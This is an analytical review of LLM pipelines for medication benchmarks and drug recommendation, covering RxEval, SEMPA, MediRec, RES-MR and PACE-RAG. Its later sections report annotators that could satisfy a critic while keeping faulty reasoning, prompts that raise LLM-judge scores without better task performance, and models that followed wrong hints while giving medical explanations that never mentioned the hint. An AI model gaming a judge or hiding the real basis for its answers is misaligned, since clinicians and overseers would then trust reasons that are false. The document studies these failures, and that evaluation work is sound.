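RxEval's orders omit the dosing interval, so neither the critic nor the models that later take the test can judge it. A first 750 mg tablet is right on either schedule, and a mistake would appear only when the second one came a day too early. The critic could at least require the chain for a drug that the kidneys clear to address kidney function, but none of its checks does this.

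### The critic's view of the record

The facts check compares a chain with the critic's inputs rather than with the patient record. One of those inputs, the profile, is an LLM's extract from the clinical note. Suppose the note reads "penicillin: rash in childhood, has since taken amoxicillin without trouble", and the extract keeps only "Penicillins (rash)". The annotator would cite an allergy that the patient has probably outgrown, and the critic would find it in the profile and approve. None of the prompts for building the questions includes a check of the profile against the note. The instruction to copy exact phrases in the extraction prompt reduces the risk, but the model can still leave something out.

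The annotator and the critic also come from the same GPT-5 series, so they may share gaps in knowledge. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that all six models they tested accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models. These were small open-weight models answering questions about medical images, so the size of the effect may not carry over to GPT-5.

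### Chains that express doubt

The commitment check makes sense because an order is a poor basis for a test question if nobody can tell why the clinician ordered the drug. A chain that fails this check gets no rewrite, so the annotator can't rescue it by deleting "presumably", one of the prompt's warning words. Uncertainty about minor details is acceptable.

But the check applies to the chain's wording, which may not match the strength of the evidence. The synthetic patient's enoxaparin order has several possible explanations, including a simple mistake. The most accurate chain would list them, and the critic would have to reject it, just as it would reject an empty chain. A chain that confidently attributed the order to the stopped warfarin would pass the commitment check and might pass the others too, since the timeline includes both the stopped warfarin and the falling INR.

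Over thousands of orders, this would favour confident chains over doubtful ones with the same evidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews studies that suggest an LLM's confidence isn't a good guide to the strength of its reasons, which makes this preference more of a problem. In one study, models reported an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of quality. If annotators rarely express doubt, the commitment check will catch only a few of the doubtful chains, and those may be the ones that describe the record most honestly.

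A different rule could let the annotator mark a drug's reason as undetermined. The pipeline could then leave that drug out of the distractor stage without treating the chain as defective. Chen and colleagues would still lose all or part of the question, but they would learn how often the record doesn't explain an order.

### What a physician reviewed

The human evidence for RxEval's quality concerns the distractors. One physician reviewed 95 of them, five from each of 19 timepoints, and judged 92 (96.8%) clearly inappropriate for the patient and 3 (3.2%) debatable.

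This is a good result for the distractors, though it comes from a small sample and a single reader. If the three debatable drugs were all at one timepoint, 5% of the sampled questions had a doubtful wrong answer, compared with 16% if they were at three different timepoints. A model that picked one of these drugs would miss the exact match, even though some doctors might defend the choice.

The review provides much less evidence about the chains, and Chen and colleagues report no physician review of them. A distractor can be plainly wrong even if the chain behind it is faulty. Amoxicillin-clavulanate contains a penicillin, so it is wrong for the synthetic patient whether or not his allergy rules out the rest of the beta-lactams. The physician could have marked it "clearly inappropriate" without noticing the mistake in step 4.

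The average question has about two correct drugs, so the 1,547 questions are based on roughly 3,100 chains. A physician could estimate how many of the accepted chains are faulty by reading a random sample of them. To work out the critic's miss rate and false-alarm rate, the physician would also need to read a sample of the chains it rejected.

### Scores on the finished questions

Chen and colleagues gave the questions to 16 LLMs. Results for five of them, and for random guessing, appear below. Precision is the share of a model's chosen drugs that clinicians had ordered, and recall is the share of the ordered drugs that the model chose. An exact match means the model chose all the ordered drugs and no others.

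| Model | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.1% | 76.5% | 84.6% | 77.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 79.2% | 70.3% | 71.9 |
| GPT-5 | 48.7% | 80.4% | 69.0% | 71.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.0% | 74.2% | 75.3% | 71.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 36.7% | 71.5% | 45.2 |
| Random guessing | 1.1% | 26.7% | 50.0% | 31.3 |

The paper's abstract gives the best exact-match score as 46.10%, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 both score higher in the results table. The 46.10% is the score for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has the highest F1.

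Exact matches become much rarer as the number of ordered drugs rises. GPT-5 matched exactly on 69.2% of the questions with one right drug and 6.0% of those with seven or more. Three models with extra medical training beat their general-purpose counterparts by only 1.2 to 2.2 points of F1. Newer general models made larger gains, with GPT-5 scoring 12.9 points above GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are no longer their makers' newest models, so the table probably understates what current models can do.

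The critic, a model from the GPT-5 series, had to judge that the evidence justified the specific drug before a chain could pass. Yet when GPT-5 took the test with the same profile and timeline, it left out 31% of the ordered drugs on average. One possible reason is that a chain points to the relevant facts in a long record, and evidence can justify a drug without making it the obvious choice. The critic may also accept evidence more readily because it can see that a clinician ordered the drug. To separate these explanations, researchers could give the critic a fluent chain for one of the distractors and list that drug among the orders.

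### The allergy test

Chen and colleagues divide the strongest models' mistakes into two kinds. In a reasoning error, the model has the facts but doesn't draw the right conclusion from them. For example, GPT-5.4 chose intravenous magnesium, which the kidneys clear, for a patient whose creatinine of 2.3 indicated poor kidney function. In an oversight error, the model misses a plainly stated fact, as when GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin for a patient with a documented heparin allergy.

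The allergy test looked at whether the models had overlooked the patient's allergies. Repeating the allergy list at the end of the prompt removed 117 of 137 allergy errors (85.4%), and the rate was nearly the same for the two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The length of the prompts may explain why the models overlooked the allergies. The median RxEval question runs to 3,111 tokens, and some exceed 100,000. An LLM processes text in order, so it reads an early allergy list before it reads the drug options. Repeating the prompt lets it read the list again after the drugs. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) found that when they repeated the whole prompt, models that answered without reasoning first improved significantly in 47 of 70 tests and got significantly worse in none. One small Gemini model's accuracy at finding the 25th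 name in a list rose from 21% to 97%. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition made little difference, with 5 improvements, 1 decline and 22 ties.

The test counted a case as fixed if the model no longer chose any drug on the allergy list, even if the model had become too cautious and also stopped choosing safe cephalosporins. Repeating the list might therefore not correct the mistake in the levofloxacin chain, which comes from treating an allergy as ruling out more drugs than it does.

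The critic reads the same long profile and timeline, followed by the chains. Any allergy that a chain cites therefore appears again near the end of the prompt, while an allergy that the chain leaves out appears only once, much earlier. If the critic is prone to the same kind of oversight, it would be most likely to miss the error in a chain for enoxaparin that never mentions the patient's heparin allergy.

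That is only a suggestion, because the test involved two lighter Gemini models choosing drugs, and RxEval's critic is a GPT-5 model with a list of checks. Chen and colleagues could test the critic by giving it chains that omit a relevant allergy, with and without the allergy list repeated at the end, and counting how many it passes each time.

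## How retry limits work in RxEval and SEMPA

In RxEval, the annotator can rewrite a refused reasoning chain up to three times. If the fourth draft also fails, Chen and colleagues discard the whole timepoint, including any drugs whose chains had passed. SEMPA, a 2026 system that recommends drugs instead of explaining past orders, also pairs a writer with a critic and limits the number of rounds. But it always returns a prescription, even if its critic scored it badly.

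### RxEval's rule

The main text of the RxEval paper implies that any failed chain can be rewritten, but under the critic's prompt only those marked REVISE can be. It isn't clear how the critic's instructions reach the annotator. The published prompt for writing distractors has a slot for feedback but the annotator's prompt doesn't, so Chen and colleagues presumably add the instructions some other way. The annotator returns the chains for all the drugs at a timepoint together, and the paper doesn't specify whether a retry replaces all of them or only the one that failed.

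The paper's text also doesn't show how often retries happen. The 11,257 candidate timepoints were reduced to 1,547 finished questions through sampling, timepoint selection, chain writing and distractor checking, which also allows up to three retries. The text gives no count for any of these stages, so we can't tell how many of the 9,710 losses happened at each one. It also doesn't give the number of chains that passed only after a rewrite, so the critic may have rejected a handful of chains or thousands.

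Discarding whole timepoints probably biases the benchmark towards timepoints with few drugs. If each drug's chain independently had a 90% chance of passing within four drafts, a timepoint with one drug would be kept 90% of the time, and a timepoint with six drugs only 53% of the time. In the finished benchmark, 55% of the questions have a single right answer.

### Fresh drafts and hard cases

The effect of retries is easiest to work out if the annotator starts afresh each time, without comments. Let *e* be the chance that a draft is faulty, *m* the critic's miss rate, and *a* the share of sound drafts that the critic accepts. The chance that it accepts any one draft is

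$$A = (1-e)\,a + e\,m$$

and the faulty share of accepted drafts is *em/A*. If the annotator may write up to *n* drafts, the chance of ending up with an accepted chain is

$$1-(1-A)^n$$

Allowing more drafts raises this yield, but for a single case it doesn't change the share of accepted drafts that are faulty, because every draft faces the same odds. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same result for AI-written answers in general. The chance of ending up with a correct answer is the yield multiplied by the share of accepted answers that are correct, so it can't exceed that share, however many drafts the model writes.

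Retries help less when some cases are harder than others, and in practice difficulty can vary widely. In an example from Iyengar, Llama-3-8B, a small open model, solves problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten tries. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of drug orders are easy to explain and 20% are hard, and that drafts are faulty 20% of the time for easy orders and 80% of the time for hard ones. Suppose also that the critic has a miss rate of 16% and a false-alarm rate of 6% (so *a* is 0.94), as LLM judges did in an experiment with planted medication errors. RxEval's critic may do better or worse. With these values, 4.1% of accepted chains are faulty for easy orders, compared with 40.5% for hard ones. The table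 shows rounded counts for 1,000 orders through four drafts.

| Draft | Chains accepted on this draft | Faulty ones among them | Faulty share on this draft | Faulty share of all accepted so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 690 | 51 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 179 | 23 | 12.9% | 8.5% |
| 3 | 59 | 13 | 22.4% | 9.4% |
| 4 | 27 | 8 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

The critic judges the fourth draft as accurately as the first, but by then most of the easy orders have passed, and nearly nine in ten of the remaining orders are hard. In total, about 264 orders pass on a retry, and about 45 of those have faulty reasoning chains.

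With no limit, the faulty share would reach 11.4%. Some pipelines work this way. In *LiveClin* (2026), a clinical benchmark, one model writes exam questions from a case report and another criticises them until the questions fully meet the critic's criteria. LiveClin's critic can check against the original case report, so its miss rate may well be lower, but a loop with no limit will still eventually accept every hard case.

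Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in computer code. They had models write programs until one passed a benchmark's standard tests, then ran a much larger set of tests to see whether it worked. The share of passing programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts allowed, steeply for some models and gradually for others. They too attribute the rise to models solving the easy tasks within a few attempts, which leaves the hard ones.

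Each correct program earned one point, giving up earned nothing, and a wrong program that passed lost points. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was to make no attempts.

Under the same scoring, four drafts seem too many for the invented orders. With a penalty of four points per faulty chain, the third draft lowers the total, because its 46 sound chains add 46 points and its 13 faulty ones subtract 52. The best limit would be two drafts. RxEval can arguably use a low limit because it has thousands of candidate timepoints and loses little by dropping one, but the benchmark would then contain fewer hard orders.

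A low-effort alternative would be to record which draft of each chain passed and have a physician read the chains that passed late. In the example, chains from the third and fourth drafts make up only 9% of those accepted but more than a fifth of the faulty ones among them. RxEval's REJECT verdict may also help, if the critic uses it mainly on hard orders. But it also applies to chains with an invented core fact, which a new draft might easily fix.

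### When the annotator answers the critic

RxEval's annotator has the critic's comments when it retries, so it doesn't start afresh. Of the 1,000 first drafts in the example, 320 are faulty, and the critic accepts 51 of these and refuses 269. If the annotator uses the comments to repair all 269 without adding new faults, and the sound drafts that the critic wrongly refused eventually pass too, only the 51 faulty chains remain, or 5.1%. If the annotator instead rewrites the 269 so that the critic accepts them with their faults still in place, 32% of the accepted chains are faulty. Starting afresh gave 10.0%, so with the same critic and the same limit, comments could roughly halve the faulty share or triple it.

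A retry could either correct or hide the levofloxacin chain's mistaken claim that a penicillin rash rules out all beta-lactams. If the critic pointed out that the patient had just taken one, ceftriaxone, an honest annotator would admit that other antibiotics were still possible, and the chain would no longer single out levofloxacin. But the annotator's task is to explain levofloxacin, and returning an empty chain could mean losing the timepoint. It would be easier to delete step 3, the chain's only mention of ceftriaxone, and leave the mistake in place.

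Comments also can't help correct an error that the critic doesn't detect. If the chain had misquoted a laboratory value as well, the critic might send it back for that alone. The annotator would correct the number, and the second draft would pass with the mistake about beta-lactams still in it.

Adding more critics might not help with such faults, because LLM judges often accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of them had been accepted by at least six of eight judges. Using the majority verdict from nine judge calls instead of one call raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of science questions, though, the majority accepted about a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single call. To find out which result applies to reasoning chains, researchers would have to test majority voting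 on a sample that experts have labelled.

There is good evidence that strong models can act on correct comments. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write text that met strict requirements, such as an exact word count. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, and the models could revise up to eight times. Average success ranged from 17.4% for a very small Qwen model to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Failed runs often repeated an earlier draft exactly.

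A GPT-5 annotator can therefore probably follow most of a critic's comments. But RxEval's comments come from another LLM, not from a program that lists every violation correctly, and an annotator that reliably follows comments will also follow bad ones.

A system can also raise its score from a judge without getting better at the task. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which a prompt change raised the share of rationales that passed an LLM judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at finding defects hadn't changed. That prompt affected every later case, while three retries affect only one chain. But something similar could happen in RxEval when the critic flags "insufficient evidence", because the annotator can respond by citing more facts that favour the drug.

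RxEval avoids one known weakness by making the critic a separate call that receives the chain as outside text. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an experiment by Tsui in which 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors when the text came from outside. The average rate of such failures was 64.5%.

The faults that remain may still be hard to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models, including GPT-3.5, corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model did, and suggests that stronger models make deeper errors. Those models had no outside feedback and are now old, so this is only weak evidence about an annotator that receives a critic's comments.

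### How SEMPA decides to stop

*Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes SEMPA, which uses two instances of the same LLM, GLM-5. A proposer writes a prescription with a rationale, and a critic scores both. The proposer works from the patient's diagnoses, procedures, laboratory results and notes, along with similar past cases and up to 300 candidate drugs, each with an "evidence card" of facts about it. Unlike RxEval's annotator, the proposer doesn't know what the clinicians ordered, so it isn't writing an after-the-fact rationale.

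The critic's score is a weighted average of four parts. Safety and coverage of the patient's conditions count for 30% each, while the fit between the drugs' molecular action and the disease and the coherence of the reasoning count for 20% each. The proposer then revises its draft using the critic's comments. The loop stops when the score rises by less than 0.15 from one round to the next, or after five rounds at most.

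This rule depends on how much the score improves between drafts, not on how high it is. A rise from 0.40 to 0.50 ends the loop, and so does a fall from 0.70 to 0.60. In both cases SEMPA uses the latest draft, even though later drafts aren't always better. In an example from *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), where a model kept rewriting its answers with no judge to compare the versions, the ninth answer beat the sixth only 40% of the time. SEMPA already scores every draft, so it could easily return the highest-scoring one.

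After the loop, a set of rules removes drugs that are contraindicated or that interact too much. The interaction rule is loose because it averages severity over every pair of drugs in the prescription. A severe interaction counts as 1, a moderate one as 0.4, a minor one as 0.1 and none as 0, and the average must not exceed 0.5. Twenty drugs make 190 pairs, so if the other pairs didn't interact at all, more than 95 would have to interact severely to break the limit. The software may apply a stricter test to individual pairs, but removing the rules raised the interaction rate only from 0.0172 to 0.0181.

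The paper's main worked example is a 71-year-old man with heart failure, diabetes, kidney disease and atrial fibrillation. The proposer's first draft had 22 drugs, including metformin and ketorolac, a painkiller that can damage the kidneys. The critic scored it 0.52 and objected to both. The second draft replaced metformin with insulin and dropped ketorolac, and scored 0.71. The third had nine drugs and scored 0.91. (The paper calls this five rounds because it numbers most of the turns separately. By the published algorithm, in which a round is one draft and one critique, it is three.)

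The critic's main objections depended on the evidence cards. When Jiang, Lei and colleagues removed the cards, the critic no longer objected to metformin and ketorolac or suggested replacing warfarin with apixaban, another anti-clotting drug. RxEval's critic has no such drug reference. A card listing ceftriaxone as a beta-lactam might help it catch the mistake in the levofloxacin chain.

But the critic can also repeat a card's errors. The metformin card ruled the drug out below a kidney filtration rate of 45, while the critic's own comment gave the usual guidance as caution below 45 and stopping below 30. The patient's rate was 38, and the critic still called metformin contraindicated. Stopping it was defensible because his heart failure had made him unstable, but "contraindicated" was too strong.

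The last revision contains a clearer failure. The critic had asked for three changes: stop amiodarone, switch warfarin to apixaban and lower the dose of gabapentin. The proposer also removed nine other drugs, saying they had no disease-specific indication. That was false for omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid, because the patient's diagnoses include acid reflux. The critic raised no objection and gave the draft its highest score. Dropping omeprazole may still have been harmless, since the clinicians apparently hadn't ordered it either.

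### SEMPA's test on 100 hospital encounters

Jiang, Lei and colleagues compared SEMPA's prescriptions with what clinicians had ordered in 100 encounters from MIMIC-IV. The table below includes SafeDrug, the strongest of four older models that learn from past prescriptions.

| Method | Jaccard (exact names) | F1 (drug classes) | Interaction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMPA | 0.312 | 0.730 | 0.017 |
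| SafeDrug | 0.307 | 0.463 | 0.076 |
| GLM-5, one plain prompt | 0.147 | 0.612 | 0.067 |
| GLM-5 with the candidate pool | 0.245 | 0.679 | 0.049 |
| SEMPA without the critic | 0.187 | 0.637 | 0.000 |

The two accuracy columns use different matching schemes. For Jaccard similarity, the predicted drug must have the same name as the one ordered. For F1, it only has to belong to the same class in ATC-3, a standard drug classification, so one anti-clotting drug can count as a match for another. SEMPA beats SafeDrug by 57.7% on F1 but by only 1.5% on Jaccard.

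Class matching is fair to a doctor who picks a good alternative, but it can hide a dangerous one. Chen and colleagues point out that heparin and enoxaparin are in the same class but differ in safety for patients with severe kidney impairment.

The paper refers readers to supplementary material for F1 scores under exact-name matching, but the Jaccard figure already sets a limit on SEMPA's. For a single prescription with Jaccard similarity *J*,

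$$F_1 = \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

A system with a mean Jaccard of 0.312 therefore can't have a mean F1 above about 0.475, which is barely higher than SafeDrug's 0.463. That comparison is somewhat unfair to SEMPA, because SafeDrug and the other older models only choose among 131 classes, so their scores are the same under both schemes. But the class-based F1 poorly measures how well a system picks individual drugs. Reflexion, a method in which one model criticises its own work, matched almost no drug names (a Jaccard of 0.012) and still had an F1 of 0.515.

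The comparisons within SEMPA are more informative about the critic and give decent evidence that it helps on this task. Removing the critic cut Jaccard from 0.312 to 0.187, the largest drop from removing any one part. Drug interactions also disappeared, but only because, without the critic, the proposer produced a short, cautious list that left some of the patient's conditions untreated.

Jiang, Lei and colleagues don't show how many rounds are worth having. They report results for different values of five other settings, but not for the limit on rounds. The nearest evidence comes from having GLM-5 rewrite the standing instructions for both roles after comparing successful and unsuccessful cases. As the instructions changed, the average number of rounds fell from 5.00 to 2.35, and Jaccard rose from 0.279 to 0.312. Since the minimum is two rounds, at least 65% of the encounters must have stopped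 there. Extra rounds may matter little once the instructions are good, but this isn't a test of the limit, because the instructions and the number of rounds changed together. The starting average of 5.00 is also odd, because a draft reaches round five only if its score rises by at least 0.15 three times in a row, and this must have happened in practically every encounter.

SEMPA identifies successful cases mainly by overlap with the clinicians' orders and gives the critic's score little weight. This is a useful safeguard because *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that self-play, in which a model improves by competing or arguing with itself, can exploit LLM judges that have no reference answer. Within a single encounter, however, SEMPA's critic has no reference answer, and the proposer is trying to satisfy it.

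The errors suggest this does some harm. Jiang, Lei and colleagues read the 23 encounters with a Jaccard below 0.20. In nine, the patient had a rare diagnosis and SEMPA missed the specific drug for it. In eight, the critic warned of damage to the kidneys or liver, and the proposer dropped the entire drug class when it could have lowered the dose. The critic didn't penalise the gap in treatment, because the new draft had the highest possible safety score.

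In the remaining six, guidelines conflicted, and the proposer and critic kept disagreeing until they reached the retry limit. RxEval can discard such a case, but a system that recommends treatment still has to respond. SEMPA returned an ambiguous prescription, but it could have flagged the disagreement for a clinician.

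## Rationales as training data in MediRec and RES-MR

In RxEval and SEMPA, a critic reads each rationale before the system uses it. MediRec and RES-MR train drug recommendation models to imitate rationales written by a larger LLM, and neither paper describes filtering those rationales before training.

### MediRec

*MediRec* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026) describes a system that uses Chinese hospital records to recommend discharge medications. The data cover 5,894 visits by 3,190 patients, who went home with about six drugs on average.

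The teacher is Qwen3-32B, an open-weight LLM. It reads a patient's record and the package leaflets for the relevant drugs, then writes a chain of reasoning in four parts: a summary of the patient, an analysis of what needs treating, an explanation of each drug the doctors prescribed and an overview of the plan. Since it explains the doctors' choices, the teacher is evidently given the prescriptions and writes its rationales after the fact. A smaller model, such as Qwen3-8B, then learns to produce the chain and the drug list from the record. The smaller model also trains on questions and answers taken from the leaflets, which raised its scores by less than 1%.

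Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes eight answers for each case, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score, or reward, is

$$R = \frac{1.5 \times F_1 + 1.5 \times \text{Jaccard} + R_{\text{format}}}{4}$$

*F*<sub>1</sub> and Jaccard compare the model's drug list with the one the patient went home with. *R*<sub>format</sub> depends only on whether the answer has the four required parts. No term compares any reasoning step with the record. A chain that misquoted a laboratory result could enter the training data, and a chain with a similar error could later receive full marks if its drug list was correct.

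The paper's sample output contains a questionable step. The patient is a 68-year-old man with diabetes, and in the chain his HbA1c of 6.2% "still requires optimization". HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over about three months, and 6.2% is already below the usual diabetes target of 7%. His fasting blood sugar of 9–10 mmol/L would have been a better argument for treatment. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some explanations may rest on broad clinical assumptions instead of evidence from the record, and that the chains don't always discuss kidney function or bleeding risk.

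### RES-MR

*RES-MR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 as the teacher. GPT-5 receives the patient's diagnoses, procedures and clinical notes, and the correct medications. It also receives facts from a medical knowledge graph, a database of links such as which drugs treat a disease and which are unsafe for patients who have it. It then writes a rationale connecting the patient to the drugs. A model with 8 billion parameters learns to write both the rationale and the drug list without being given the correct medications.

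The retrieved facts should help GPT-5 get general pharmacology right, but the paper doesn't describe any check that GPT-5 used them properly or that what it wrote about the patient is in the record.

The reinforcement learning stage is more elaborate than MediRec's, with a reward of the form

$$R = (1-\rho)R_e - \rho R_s$$

where *ρ* sets the balance between benefit and safety. The benefit term, *R*<sub>e</sub>, rises with the overlap between the recommended and prescribed drugs, and with their resemblance to drugs that the knowledge graph lists as suitable. The safety term, *R*<sub>s</sub>, rises with drug interactions and with drugs that exceed a patient's "risk boundary". An answer that breaks the required format or names a nonexistent drug scores −100. That penalty can stop the model from inventing a drug, but not from inventing a laboratory result.

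The risk boundary comes from the patient's earlier prescriptions. It loosens if past doctors prescribed drugs similar to those flagged in the knowledge graph. This method treats past prescriptions as evidence of what the patient can tolerate, so an earlier prescribing mistake could make the system more likely to accept a new one.

Wang and colleagues call the resulting explanations verifiable, but their examples are hard to verify. One recommends neostigmine and glycopyrronium, which doctors use together to reverse muscle relaxants, because the patient had been on a heart-lung machine. The reason for reversal would be the muscle relaxants given for the operation, not the machine, but the quoted explanation doesn't mention them. Another recommends potassium to replace losses from "aggressive diuresis", meaning heavy use of drugs that increase urine output. The paper's list of inputs doesn't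 include laboratory results or drugs given during the stay, so it's unclear what basis the model had for calling the treatment aggressive.

### What the rationales add to accuracy

Both papers compare versions of their system with and without rationales. The table gives the Jaccard similarity between recommended and prescribed drugs. The two systems use different data, so only the differences within a column are meaningful.

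| Training | MediRec (Qwen3-8B) | RES-MR (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Drug lists without rationales | 0.454 | 0.241 |
| Rationales, no reinforcement learning | 0.440 | 0.267 |
| Rationales, then reinforcement learning | 0.463 | 0.280 |

In MediRec, training the model to write rationales made its drug lists slightly worse, but reinforcement learning then made them better than before. The same happened with a second model, GLM4-9B. Li and colleagues didn't try reinforcement learning on a model trained only on drug lists, so the final gain may not come from the rationales at all. A rival system that outputs only a list had a Jaccard score of 0.472, higher than all three versions of MediRec. Removing the format reward hardly changed MediRec's score, which was 0.464 without it.

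The rationales helped in RES-MR, though it isn't clear whether the version without them also went through reinforcement learning. The result is good evidence that the rationales are useful for training, but much weaker evidence that they are true. Listing a patient's conditions before choosing drugs may help a model cover them all, even if it then links a drug to the wrong condition.

The direct evidence on RES-MR's explanations has a similar gap. One measure, BLEURT, scores how close an explanation is in meaning to a reference text. If the references were GPT-5's own rationales, as seems likely, a high score mostly means that RES-MR imitated GPT-5 well. Wang and colleagues also had three people with medical or pharmaceutical training compare explanations for 50 cases without knowing which system wrote them. These raters preferred RES-MR's explanations, as did GPT-5. Their preferences don't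 give an error rate, because the better of two explanations can still be wrong. The paper leaves self-verification to future work.

### Why a reward for the right drug doesn't reward a true reason

Suppose doctors prescribed six drugs, including trazodone for sleep. MediRec's model writes two answers, both in the correct format. The first gives true reasons for five of the drugs and leaves out the sixth. The second lists all six, but it explains trazodone as a treatment for depression and cites a blood result that isn't in the record.

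The first answer has an F1 of 0.91 and a Jaccard of 0.83, so its reward is 0.90. The second answer's reward is 1.00. Training therefore pushes the model towards the answer with the false reason and the invented result. If the first answer had included the sixth drug, training would have reinforced both answers equally.

A recommendation can also lower the reward when the reason for it is true. MediRec's sample patient had a vitamin D level of 19.54 ng/mL, which the chain labels a deficiency, and the model recommended a supplement. Li and colleagues give vitamin D as an example of a drug the model may recommend too often. If this patient's doctors hadn't prescribed it, the recommendation would have lowered the reward even though the reason for it was in the record.

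Fixing this would require a reward that depends on the reasoning steps. A step-level verifier, which scores each step of a chain, could supply one, but neither system uses such a verifier. If one were used, its misses would matter a great deal, because training would favour the faults it tended to accept.

### PACE-RAG and the habits of other doctors

*PACE-RAG* (Huh, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) needs no special training and checks a draft prescription against what doctors gave similar patients. An LLM writes the draft, then copies up to two pressing problems word for word from the patient's note. For each problem, the system retrieves up to seven past cases and lists the drugs that doctors added to treat that problem. It then uses these lists to revise the draft.

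The paper describes a revision step that can stop a current drug if the record documents a side effect or another reason against it. But the published prompt keeps every drug the patient already takes, so the check can only block new ones. The prompt normally accepts a new drug from the draft only if that drug is on one of the lists.

Huh and colleagues tested the system on 767 visits by 64 people with Parkinson's disease at a Korean hospital. It kept 99.85% of the drugs that doctors continued, but identified only 1.4% of those they stopped and 0.9% of those they added. Its F1 score was 80.8 out of 100, compared with 80.1 for copying the previous prescription. On MIMIC-IV the gap was wider, at 47.2 against 40.6, but the system still identified few of the changes. The rule about current drugs isn't the only reason it missed changes, because removing the rule left both F1 scores almost unchanged.

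The check can show that doctors have used a drug for a particular problem. This evidence is useful because it comes from real prescriptions and so doesn't depend only on what the LLM learned in training. But the check can't show that the drug is safe for this patient, or that the usual practice is right. Most clinical settings avoid cephalosporins in people with a penicillin allergy, so similar patients would probably have received drugs like levofloxacin. A prescription that rests on the mistake about beta-lactams could therefore easily pass the check.

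Huh and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether the drugs on the lists made clinical sense for the problems. It approved 96% of them in the Parkinson's data and 84% in MIMIC-IV. But they had told it to answer yes when uncertain, so it probably missed some poor matches.

PACE-RAG finishes by writing a summary that explains each drug. Three Parkinson's specialists compared its output with that of a simpler system that uses similar patients. They preferred PACE-RAG in 43% of comparisons and the simpler system in 31%. In one of the paper's examples, a patient with parkinsonism and a numb leg takes amantadine. The summary justifies continuing the drug on the grounds that it works for dyskinesia (involuntary movements) and "off" periods, when a dose wears off. Both are mainly complications of treatment with another drug, levodopa. Neither problem appears in the visits shown, and amantadine is the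 only Parkinson's drug in the earlier plans.

The summary also cites the patient's stable condition as a reason to continue. But the prompt requires the system to keep every current drug, so amantadine would have stayed on the list even if the patient had been unstable.

### Testing whether the stated reasons drive the answer

In that example, the published prompt shows why the drug stayed. Usually nobody can look up what produced a model's answer, so researchers change the input and see whether the answer changes.

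The result also matters for training. If a model's written steps determine which drugs it picks, steps that misread the record should lead to wrong drugs more often, so rewarding the right drugs would indirectly favour sound steps. If the steps have little effect on the choice of drugs, that reward is unlikely to improve the steps much.

Afolabi and colleagues ran three tests of this kind on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The makers of all three have since released newer models. All three tests used the same 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set written in the style of US medical licensing exams.

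Each model answered a question in up to five steps and quoted the words in the question that supported each step. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. If the model had relied on those words, its answer might change, but it changed only 10% to 12% of the time.

That is less damning than it sounds, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same answer. In the paper's example, a baby has repeated bacterial infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. Blacking out "recurrent bacterial infections" leaves the next sentence, which mentions hospital stays for bacterial infections, so a model could rely on that and still give the same answer. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

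They also report that removing cited evidence helped more often than it harmed, and take this as likely evidence that the explanations were unfaithful. That comparison is misleading because the models started with far more right answers than wrong ones. For ChatGPT-5, removals made 5% of 92 right answers wrong and corrected 31% of 8 wrong ones, or about 4.6 answers lost and 2.5 gained per 100 questions. For Claude, the figures are 9.5 and 2.0. (This supports the appendix, where Claude's accuracy falls from 86% to 78%, over the main text, which reports a fall of one point.) Removing cited evidence therefore did more harm than good overall, as one would expect if the models were using at least some of it.

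The researchers reordered the options in three solved examples so that the right answer was always B, then asked each model a question whose right answer was not B. The models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time, so there was almost no bias for their explanations to hide.

In the test with by far the largest effect, the researchers added a hint to the question that named one option as correct, and the hint was sometimes wrong.

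| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the wrong hinted option | Mentioned relying on the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Following the hint isn't very surprising, since a model may treat it as reliable information from the user. The more important result is that ChatGPT-5 and Gemini gave medical reasons for the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. The researchers searched for set phrases to detect mentions, so they may have missed subtle ones. Claude often mentioned wrong hints, but it followed them about 80% of the time whether it mentioned them or not. When the hint was right, the search found no mention of it in Claude's 100 explanations.

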